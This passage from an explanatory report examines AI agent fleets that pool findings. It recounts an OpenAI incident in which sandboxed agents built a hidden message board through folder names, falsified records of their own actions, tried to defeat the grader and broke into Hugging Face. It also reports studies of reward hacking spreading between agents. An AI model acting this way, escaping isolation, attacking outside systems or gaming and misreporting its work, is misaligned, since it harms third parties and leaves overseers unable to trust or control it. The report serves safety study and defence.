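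| Moltbook | Nothing beyond their own judgement | Poorly for hard questions | Researchers chose the questions; agents chose whether to reply | Single models, with and without the comments |

People gave each of the four successful fleets a common goal, while Moltbook's agents had none. A goal and some way to check findings therefore look important, though five cases that differ in so many ways can't show which matters more. The successes are also a biased sample, because companies announce the searches that work. OpenAI's agents used about 170 billion output tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the announcement reports one solution to those problems, the Euler result.

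The searches for security flaws and viral enzymes are easy to divide among isolated agents, so sharing adds less beyond preventing duplicated work. Pooling should help more with Navier–Stokes and the kissing number, where one agent's discovery gave others a new place to start, as in the invented task with five discoveries. Nobody has run agents on either problem with sharing switched off.

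## The July 2026 message board at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large fleet of agents that were supposed to have no way of sharing information, but some found one while taking a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them ended up on a message board that nobody at the company had set up, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

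The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report.

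### How isolated agents found each other

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a *flag*. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, each in a *sandbox*, a virtual computer meant to be cut off from the internet and other agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

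Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for help.

All the sandboxes could reach one shared store from which agents installed software, and some agents noticed traces of other agents' downloads there. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible realised that other agents could see the names of folders it created in the store. It put a request for help in a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

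Agents had done this before. In May, during training, an agent left a note in the same store asking for a missing file, and others began to reply and add their own notes. Heavy use by agents crashed the store on July 4. Rebuilding the store erased the old board before the people leading the response understood what the board was. Agents were posting again within three days.

OpenAI believes that training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels, and that this made them more likely to come up with the idea of a board. If so, the rebuild removed the text that agents had shared, but the tendency to share it remained in the model's weights.

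### From requests for help to joint projects

Agents used the board mainly to share what they knew. Over the whole period, about half of the messages and files that Wijk and colleagues could classify were replies, ideas or other information. A quarter were questions or requests, and only about 5% were attempts to coordinate work. In the first hours, though, agents mostly asked questions.

Within about four hours, the agents made their most useful discovery, a way to work out the correct flag for any task. One agent suggested it, and another confirmed it against a real flag. Submitting the correct flag would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's grader checked nothing else. But agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the grader would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had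 seen its flag, and warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

The board thus spread a correct answer along with a false belief that stopped agents from using it. The agents would have had trouble correcting the belief, because each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, and it never saw its score. For the next few days, agents on the board spent most of their effort trying to get past a check that didn't exist.

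About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder posted a dossier of its findings and unfinished projects so that the new agent could take over. The new agent decided not to examine one part of the system because the dossier showed that the founder had already done so. The agents arranged this handover themselves, though it was similar to those that operators arrange when an agent's context is nearly full.

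The successor soon became the board's main coordinator. It wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and assigned hundreds of jobs to other agents. Many of those agents passed on parts of their jobs. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor gave about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on July 9 to 5% on July 11, as other coordinators appeared. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with the successor.

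Its projects followed three approaches: replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering the records of what agents had done, and interfering with the grading. These projects took up most of the board's activity from the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents acted as coordinators, but they were still peers of the others, because agents were free to ignore an assignment.

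### Mailboxes, owners and vetoes

By the evening of July 9, the list of messages at the top level of the board had grown to 14 megabytes, probably several times what fits in a million-token context, so no agent could have read it all at once. One agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first, and two agents with the same task began writing to each other this way. Eight hours after that, another agent saw a mailbox and copied the idea. By July 13, nearly 20,000 messages had gone through mailboxes.

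The agents also developed rules about who could change shared files. An agent could declare itself the *owner* of a job, ask others to *hold*, or *veto* a plan. In one team, a file that everyone needed disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

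These rules often failed. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, which was too little time for any of them to reply. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a request to hold. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's constant updates were blocking another team's queue and that it had ignored requests to pause.

Anyone could also post under any name. On July 13, an agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Within about an hour, agents began signing important messages cryptographically so readers could check who sent them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

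### How one finding redirected hundreds of agents

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the grader, because the company's servers might have held the grader's code or records of earlier attempts at the test. On July 10, one agent found working login credentials that users had accidentally made public, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a flaw that let it read private files on Hugging Face's servers.

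A second agent reproduced the result and posted its version, and hundreds of agents then left their other projects. Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. By the afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

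Few of the agents seem to have been following orders. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, 25 as having an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The researchers didn't check these classifications closely, but the gap between the first number and the other two is large. A finding could redirect the fleet quickly because nearly all the agents wanted the same thing and could see how the finding might help.

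Findings also spread better when they were easy to reuse. On July 9, an agent announced a way to falsify parts of the record of its own actions and posted working code. By the end of the day, at least 30 agents had falsified records. Three others had apparently done so earlier, but their methods never spread. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because none of the three seems to have posted a ready-made package.

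Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, but more often they set their doubts aside. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents occasionally restrained each other. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent dropped it.

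OpenAI reports that agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Around 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the researchers identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

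Some agents used discoveries they had played no part in making. A GPT-5.6 agent used a credential from the board to read protected data. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's software store and used it to regain administrator access to the store. This fits the definition of fleet-level learning. No controlled comparison exists, but the later agents' access depended directly on what the earlier ones had left.

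### Experiments that put an agent's own task at risk

Agents were trying to find out how the grader worked, but it ran only after they had submitted an answer and stopped. One agent found a way round this using the board. Before submitting, an agent could leave behind a small program that would post a message when the grader started. That agent would never see the message, and a mistake in the program might make it fail its own task, but the others would learn something about the grader.

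Most benefits of pooling come from saving time, but this one gives agents information that a lone agent can't get however long it works, because it has to stop before the information exists. A fleet of isolated agents wouldn't help either, because no agent still working on the problem would see the evidence. The agents needed a place where those still running could see the final results of those that had finished.

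Such an experiment can be worthwhile for the group even when it lowers the agent's own chance of success. Suppose it makes one agent fail a task it had a 20% chance of solving, but raises the chances of 700 others by one percentage point each. On average, the group loses 0.2 solved tasks and gains seven. This assumes the result helps the others, which the agents usually couldn't know beforehand.

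The first attempts, on July 9, confirmed only that something had read the file containing the flag. Some agents set off their own programs by accident and apologised for the false alarms. The agent that had proposed the idea decided that the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit, and deleted its program minutes before submitting.

The main coordinator later revived the project and told some agents to recruit volunteers. The recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or believed they would fail anyway. Early on July 11, one volunteer submitted its task with technical help from about half a dozen others, and its program revealed the beginning of the command that started the grader. Later volunteers used that information to aim their programs more precisely.

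Other agents risked their tasks in different ways. Some agreed to shut down the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If no replacement appeared, they had no way to restore the original. One agent tried to postpone a test it had promised to run, and another urged it to keep its word because the result "saves hundreds". The first agent's reasoning suggests it gave in, though the researchers couldn't confirm that it ran the test.

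Agents could also learn from failed experiments. When they wanted to know whether they could deliberately reset their own virtual machines, one volunteered to try and never reported back. Within ten minutes, others had concluded that the damage was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test. But agents sometimes ran the same dangerous experiment at the same time. On the evening of July 9, seven agents stopped running within a five-minute period, just before another agent warned against a test that volunteers had been trying. Wijk and colleagues didn't confirm that the test was the cause.

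### How much pooling added

OpenAI says that sharing discoveries amplified the agents' capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". Wijk and colleagues reach a similar but more cautious conclusion. They think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones, but say that it is hard to judge how difficult these were without further experiments. The results seem to have depended on the board to different degrees:

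| Result | How the agents got there | Could a lone agent have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| The correct flag for any task | One agent suggested a method and another confirmed it | Probably, since the necessary information was public |
| Part of the command that starts the grader | A volunteer ended its run, with help from others | No, because the grader starts after the agent has stopped |
| False entries in records of their own actions | At least a dozen agents developed methods and nearly a hundred copied them | Yes for a simple version, which three agents apparently found separately |
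| Access to Hugging Face's servers | Several agents made successive discoveries | Possibly, since one agent made the first two |
| An easier program in place of the original target | Agents built replacements but never got them to load | Unknown, since the group failed too |

The intrusion resembles the invented task described earlier, which needs five discoveries in sequence and where pooling lets a different agent make each one. Wijk and colleagues trace the login credentials and the first flaw to one agent, and the first code run on the servers to another. But OpenAI attributes the main chain of intrusions to "an instance" of its research model, so one agent may have done more of the work than the number of participants suggests.

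By July 13, the group had not achieved its main goal of finding a general way to make cheating look like a real solution. The sudden stop on July 12 may have cut the effort short, but the goal was a mistake because the flag alone was enough to pass. OpenAI writes that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". An isolated agent that found the flag and submitted it would have passed without any of the later work.

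The agents also duplicated or wasted much of their effort. They invented the mailbox twice and started a second board without noticing an earlier one. They were overconfident in predicting when their virtual machines would reset, and in one case some agents persuaded others to rush their plans to avoid a reset that never happened. Agents also searched Hugging Face's network for a link to their own test and found no evidence of one.

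There was no control group. Tens of thousands of agents took the test and only about 1,200 used the board, but agents with hard tasks and large budgets were more likely to reach it, so the two groups would have differed even without any sharing. OpenAI has deactivated the model, so nobody can easily run a matching fleet of isolated agents on it. OpenAI also withheld the sizes of the agents' budgets, so outsiders can't compare what the group achieved with the resources it used.

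The case is therefore good evidence that agents can quickly organise around shared findings and that pooling can give them information no agent could get alone, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much more a fleet achieves overall by pooling what it learns.

### How reliable the record is

The investigators had an unusually complete record: about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, so there were far fewer messages and files than entries. To check whether any agents were missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and the likely agent behind another six. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the relevant activity on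 the board.

The record still has gaps. The investigation covered almost nothing before July 7 or after July 13, and agents also communicated in other places. At least 96 transcripts contain records that agents had falsified. The falsifications the researchers found were all obvious small tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to notice.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers say they noted any important removals. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that this affected some of their decisions about the report.

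A bigger problem is that three people couldn't read this much text, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to search and summarize the transcripts. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when drawing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this could have made the activity look more impressive and better coordinated than it was, which matters a great deal when judging pooling from this case.

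The investigators at first mistook part of the main coordinator's name for a phase of a project. Greenblatt says in a post about the work that they learned of that agent's story, the falsified records and the broad structure of the projects only on their third visit. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they studied, but each could read only a tiny fraction of the material. Greenblatt concludes that there are no good methods yet for understanding or overseeing large groups of agents.

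The basic numbers, such as how many agents used the board, are more reliable than the explanations of why the agents acted as they did. The researchers traced individual messages to their authors but had to rely on AI summaries for much of the agents' reasoning.

### What the incident means for testing

Developers often judge how dangerous a model is by testing single agents. That can understate what the model can do in a fleet, where one agent can find a password, another can use it and a third can continue after both have stopped. An attacker could give such a fleet a message board from the start. To measure this risk, a developer would also have to test a fleet whose agents share what they learn.

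A hidden channel can also make a single agent look more capable than it is. If an agent solves a task using another agent's findings, its score doesn't measure what it can do alone. Repeated attempts that share findings also aren't independent, so a developer can't use them to calculate the chance that one of many isolated agents would succeed.

Short tests may miss the problem. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board, so a developer who sees no communication in a short test might wrongly conclude that the agents would also stay isolated when given several days. Impossible tasks make the problem worse, because an agent that keeps trying has nothing left to explore except its surroundings.

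Isolation has to cover every service that the agents share. To communicate, the agents needed only a place where one could write and another could read, and folder names were enough. Blocking the internet doesn't close such a channel. It would be safer to give each agent its own copy of the software store, or to let agents read a common store but not change it in any way. Before a test, a developer could also check for such channels by having an agent in one sandbox leave a harmless marker and seeing whether an agent in another can find it.

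These agents had fewer safeguards than the ones OpenAI's customers use. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that attempts to compromise its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model used the harness and instructions from its commercial products. The incident therefore can't be used to estimate how often customers' agents would behave this way, but it shows that developers need strong isolation for tests that deliberately remove such safeguards.

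### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, removed the shared software store from the affected research system and locked away the research model. It says high-risk code must now run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls, so breaking through one isn't enough to escape. It is also using its own models to look for weaknesses in these defences.

The second change is closer monitoring. No system checked the agents' reasoning during this test. OpenAI now requires such checks whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made this judgement in hindsight,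 after studying the incident and improving its monitoring.

OpenAI is also changing how it trains models so that agents will stop or ask for help when a task is broken, keep to their original permissions, and distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. Teaching the right amount of distrust is difficult because OpenAI also trains agents to work together, and an agent that ignores every message from its peers can't benefit from what they learn.

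OpenAI is rewriting its rules for responding to incidents because its staff missed several warnings. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board. On June 27, responders investigated a security alert and traced it to agents using the software store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Under the new rules, unauthorised coordination between agents can itself trigger an escalation, and the company will specify who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

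OpenAI also plans to test how well agents resist messages from unverified sources. Its published plan doesn't include measuring how much more a fleet can do when its agents share what they find.

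## What happens when copies think alike

The argument for pooling assumes that copies search different places and can trust what the others post. Both assumptions can fail because copies of one model share its habits and mistakes. On OpenAI's message board, two agents invented the same mailbox about five hours apart, and many others spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist.

### Many agents, one idea

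In an early version of the game-building experiment described earlier, Anthropic started all 30 agents at the same moment, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When agents had to write short stories on any subject they liked, several agents across several runs called their first one "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each had to build something impressive, over half chose a ray tracer, which draws realistic light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

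Copies can do more harm when they choose the same strategy than when they choose the same name. Anthropic also had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Research agents also duplicate each other's work. In a test in *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents tried to improve a program for training a model without seeing each other's results. Within their first two experiments, five found the same improvement, which was to halve the amount of data the program processed before each update. These duplicates used about a third of the 50-experiment budget. The agents that got further then pursued different changes and ended up with programs that couldn't be combined. A shared board could have helped with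 both problems.

Separate instances of a model can produce less varied ideas than a single instance. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that product ideas were much more alike when each came from a separate session than when the model wrote them as a list, probably because a model writing a list has its earlier ideas in its context and can avoid repeating them. Giving the model varied personas and constraints made its ideas more diverse, but people working without AI still produced the most diverse ones.

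### Nine copies on one research problem

Another remedy is to start each copy in a different place. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* with nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, which means training a capable model with only a weaker one as its teacher. It stands in for the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

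In the main task, a small model judged which of two chatbot replies was better, and a larger model learned from those judgements, including the wrong ones. The agents looked for training methods that would make the larger model as accurate as possible. The researchers measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

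The best possible score here is the larger model's score when it learns from correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the larger model could reach 80%. A method that gets the larger model to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.75.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, but all nine could post findings on a forum and exchange code through a common store. They sent their predictions to an outside server, which returned a score. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

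The comparison favours the agents because they could invent new methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, which let them adjust their methods to the test. Some agents cheated, for example by finding patterns in the data that gave away the answers, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified those entries.

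The best method also worked on mathematics data, with a PGR of 0.94, and on coding data, with a PGR of 0.47. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained only half a point, which could be chance. Anthropic's summary calls the method in that test the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues describe testing one that had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have been tested in production.

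Wen and colleagues suspect they extracted Sonnet 4's judgements too crudely. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they were developed on. Pooling could make this worse, because once one agent finds such a feature, the others can build on it.

### Measuring how varied the ideas are

Each of the nine agents was given a vague starting direction, such as using tools for examining a model's internal workings or changing how much weight training gave to different examples. A second team of nine, run for comparison with no assigned directions, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, though still almost three times the human baseline.

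To see how varied the ideas were, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each one into one of 11 families of methods. They then calculated the *Shannon entropy* of the agents' choices:

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of agents working on family *i*. If all nine agents choose the same family, the entropy is 0 bits. If they choose nine different ones, it is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits.

Suppose six of nine agents have a model learn from its own answers, two combine several models and one filters the data. Their shares of 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9 contribute 0.39, 0.48 and 0.35 bits, for a total of 1.22. Raising 2 to the power of 1.22 gives 2.3, so the nine agents are about as varied as a team spread evenly over 2.3 families. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) uses an equivalent calculation to count how many different proposals a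 group of agents effectively made.

The team with assigned directions stayed varied, while the other team's entropy soon fell sharply as its agents converged on a few families of ideas. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance didn't solve the problem, because too many of them belonged to the same few families.

This experiment changed the variety of starting points but never switched off sharing, so it can't show how much the forum contributed, or whether the undirected agents converged because they had the same weights or because they read each other's posts. To separate these causes, someone would have to run teams without sharing, both with and without assigned directions. Since the researchers ran only one team of each kind, luck could also explain part of the difference.

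### Different starts that soon converged

A larger follow-up makes assigned directions look less useful. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents train small models out of bad behaviour such as flattery or deception. The agents shared a forum and a leaderboard.

In one experiment, teams of five agents tried to make a model resist disguised harmful requests. Seven teams received no suggestions, seven received one human researcher's idea for all their agents to start from, and seven received a different human idea for each agent. Five different ideas widened the search at first, to 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 bits for a single shared idea, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 proposals. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to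 1.3 families. Their final scores were also similar, with the teams that received no suggestions slightly ahead.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Wen and colleagues, because the tasks and models were different, and the agents in the follow-up were allowed to drop their first idea if another was clearly better. But 21 teams are stronger evidence than two. Giving agents different instructions at the start may not be enough to keep them varied.

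Converging can also make sense if the agents have found the best approach. Across the ten kinds of bad behaviour, teams with more varied ideas didn't generally score higher, and scores kept rising as variety slowly fell. But *FML-bench* (2025) found that among agents using the same model, those that explored more widely tended to do better.

In the search for ways to reduce flattery, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, a technique based on a published method. To check whether the agents were missing something better, Chen and colleagues repeated the search and rejected any proposal that another model judged too predictable. The new winner scored at least as well as the original on the tests it was meant to improve, but did worse in a separate audit. The same restriction on a search for ways to reduce power-seeking led to a method that did much better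 in the audit, so in that case the agents had missed a good idea by staying with familiar ones.

Chen and colleagues also removed the forum and leaderboard from the work on flattery. The best method then closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3% when agents could share. They ran each version once, and scores from repeated runs differed by more than these 6.2 percentage points, so the result is only a hint that sharing helped.

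### Mixing models

An operator can also build a fleet from different models. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared research ideas from AI agents with human papers in the same areas, using a measure of breadth that is higher when ideas are less alike. The AI ideas scored 0.554 and the human papers 0.599. Ideas from different models, compared with each other, scored 0.570. Mixing models would close only about a third of the gap with human researchers.

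That fits the earlier concern that different models have related blind spots because they learned from much of the same data. But models that produce similar research ideas may still fail on different problems, and they can differ greatly in other ways, such as whether they follow rules.

### Sharing later and with fewer agents

If agents read each other's work from the start, one early guess can influence all of them. In *BioMedArena* (2026), by Wu, Zhou and colleagues, four instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on the same question privately for a set number of rounds before they began to share. The table shows their accuracy on 149 hard biology and chemistry questions and 205 questions about analysing biological data.

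| When the agents began sharing | Biology and chemistry | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 32.9% | 32.2% |
| After 5 rounds | 37.6% | 36.1% |
| After 10 rounds | 41.6% | 42.4% |
| After 15 rounds | 39.6% | 37.6% |
| Never, with a majority vote | 35.6% | 35.6% |

Sharing from the start did worse than not sharing at all, while waiting ten rounds did best on both sets of questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that early findings are often poor and mislead the other agents. They picked ten rounds after trying several settings, so its lead may be partly luck. The agents that never shared also used a somewhat different harness. But every delay the researchers tried beat immediate sharing on both sets.

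An operator could also let each agent see the work of only a few others. Research on groups gives mixed support for this, as *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) explains. Lazer and Friedman simulated groups searching for solutions and concluded that groups with fewer connections kept more variety and could do better on complex problems. But when Mason and Watts tested this prediction with people, groups did better if information had a shorter path between members, even on complex problems.

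Mason and Watts's explanation is that people copied their neighbours only partly and inaccurately, which preserved enough variety. Software agents can copy a file exactly, so a fleet may behave more like the simulation than like the human groups. If so, limiting connections could help agents more than it helps people. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) cites research in which language models with fewer links reasoned as well as fully connected ones, or better, while using less computation.

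Restricting what agents see can also worsen their results. In early trials, Wen and colleagues got the best results by copying every finding into each agent's sandbox, where the agent could browse them freely. Agents that had to search a remote database missed findings they didn't know to look for. One compromise is to keep the agents apart at first and give them full access later.

### Believing too much and too little

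Once agents share information, they have to judge what to believe. Anthropic tested whether an agent could notice that one of its sources was lying. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by noticing contradictions.

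As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Agents running the weaker models kept giving weight to a source that the others had contradicted.

In the earlier test, where facts were spread across a group, most models failed in the opposite way. They went with what everyone already believed and gave too little weight to facts that only one agent held.

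Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical of every claim would help with the first problem but worsen the second, so agents need to trust some claims more than others. An operator can make this easier by having two agents check the same important fact separately, so that a false report conflicts with a true one.

### How a shortcut becomes a habit

Pooling spreads facts and also ways of working, including bad ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this at Harvard Business School. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test by writing code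 aimed at that test.

When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. A shared file showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The difference between 94% and 4% exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. Vaid didn't choose which of these agents would see one, since the cheats came from live teammates. Teams with only honest work may have had problems where cheating was less tempting. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled what the shared file contained:

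| Model | No accepted cheats | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large. The 44% in the first row probably comes from a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In another experiment, that sentence was enough to make 30 of 68 agents working alone cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

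The habit could also carry over to a new problem. When agents continued in the same conversation with an empty shared file, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A fork inherits the whole conversation, so it might also pick up a bad habit that a fresh instance with notes would mostly avoid.

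In larger networks of 256 agents, each agent could see six neighbours' code. Vaid planted one cheater in each network and didn't mark any code as accepted. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On the other problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so whether a habit spreads depends heavily on the task.

### Weaknesses that every copy has

The average effect was much smaller in a second experiment. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, ran 420 teams of three agents on similar impossible tasks. A scripted teammate said it had cheated, said it had reported the faulty test, or said nothing. The share of agents that cheated was 62.9% when the teammate said nothing, 66.2% when it said it had cheated, and 55.7% when it said it had reported the test.

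The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The message could change an agent's behaviour only if the agent hadn't already chosen whether to cheat. Most GPT-5.6 Sol agents had cheated before the teammate posted, and none read the message. The message only described a cheat, and every agent had a different task, whereas Vaid's agents saw working code for their own problem. These differences probably explain why Vaid found a stronger effect.

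The table also shows how uniform copies can be. All 180 GPT-5.6 Sol agents cheated, so adding more of them would not have produced an honest one. An attacker who found an input that misled one copy could probably use it to mislead the rest of the fleet. Uniformity also helps developers, who can learn a lot about all the copies by testing a few.

Mixing models makes the whole fleet less likely to fail in the same way. When a teammate admitted cheating, the two Claude models told the user in 87% to 97% of their reports, while the other models did so in at most 20%. One agent that reports cheating could alert the operator even if the rest of the fleet stayed silent. Ozer and colleagues also ran 60 teams that mixed models from different companies. Cheating still rose from 60% with a silent teammate to 72% with a cheating one, so mixing models didn't by itself stop the cheating teammate's influence,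 though this part of the experiment was small.

### Correcting a shared record

An "accepted" label on code that breaks the rules works like a false entry in a shared memory, because it presents bad work to other agents as good. Correcting the label helps only partly. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

Results were better when another agent reviewed the code before it was labelled, but this wasn't enough either. The reviewer, which also ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, approved only one of 172 cheats. But 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats, nearly all marked "rejected", also cheated. They could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing such code from the record would help. Removing it would conflict with the usual advice to post failures so that others can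 avoid them, but an operator could remove the code and keep a description of what went wrong.

Warnings from honest agents were most useful early on. When the record had no labels, one warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. In another test, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. But once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Filters that keep bad lessons out of a shared memory are therefore likely to help more than later corrections.

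The reviewer's success shows that a copy assigned to look for a fault can catch it in other copies' work. But a copy isn't a reliable check for mistakes that the model doesn't recognise. Those require a different kind of check, such as hidden tests, another model or a person. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

Chen and colleagues used several checks of this kind. A separate program scored each trained model, and the agents never saw the test questions. Before training began, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method. The system locked the paper so that the agent couldn't change its explanation to fit the result. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the code matched the paper.

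The researchers still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two thirds of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. On a shared leaderboard, a lucky score can lead other agents to copy a method that is no better than the rest. Repeating the test before posting a record would reduce this risk.

Recording who found what also helps. In Wu and colleagues' system, every shared entry names its source, and agents that have contributed more entries get more weight in the final vote. This weighting raised accuracy from 40.9% to 41.6% on the biology and chemistry questions, which is one extra correct answer, and from 40.4% to 42.4% on data analysis. But it gives more influence to agents that post often, whether or not they are right. The names may be more useful for tracing a claim to its origin, so that if ten agents repeat one agent's finding,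 the others can see that it has only one source.

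## How returns change as a fleet grows

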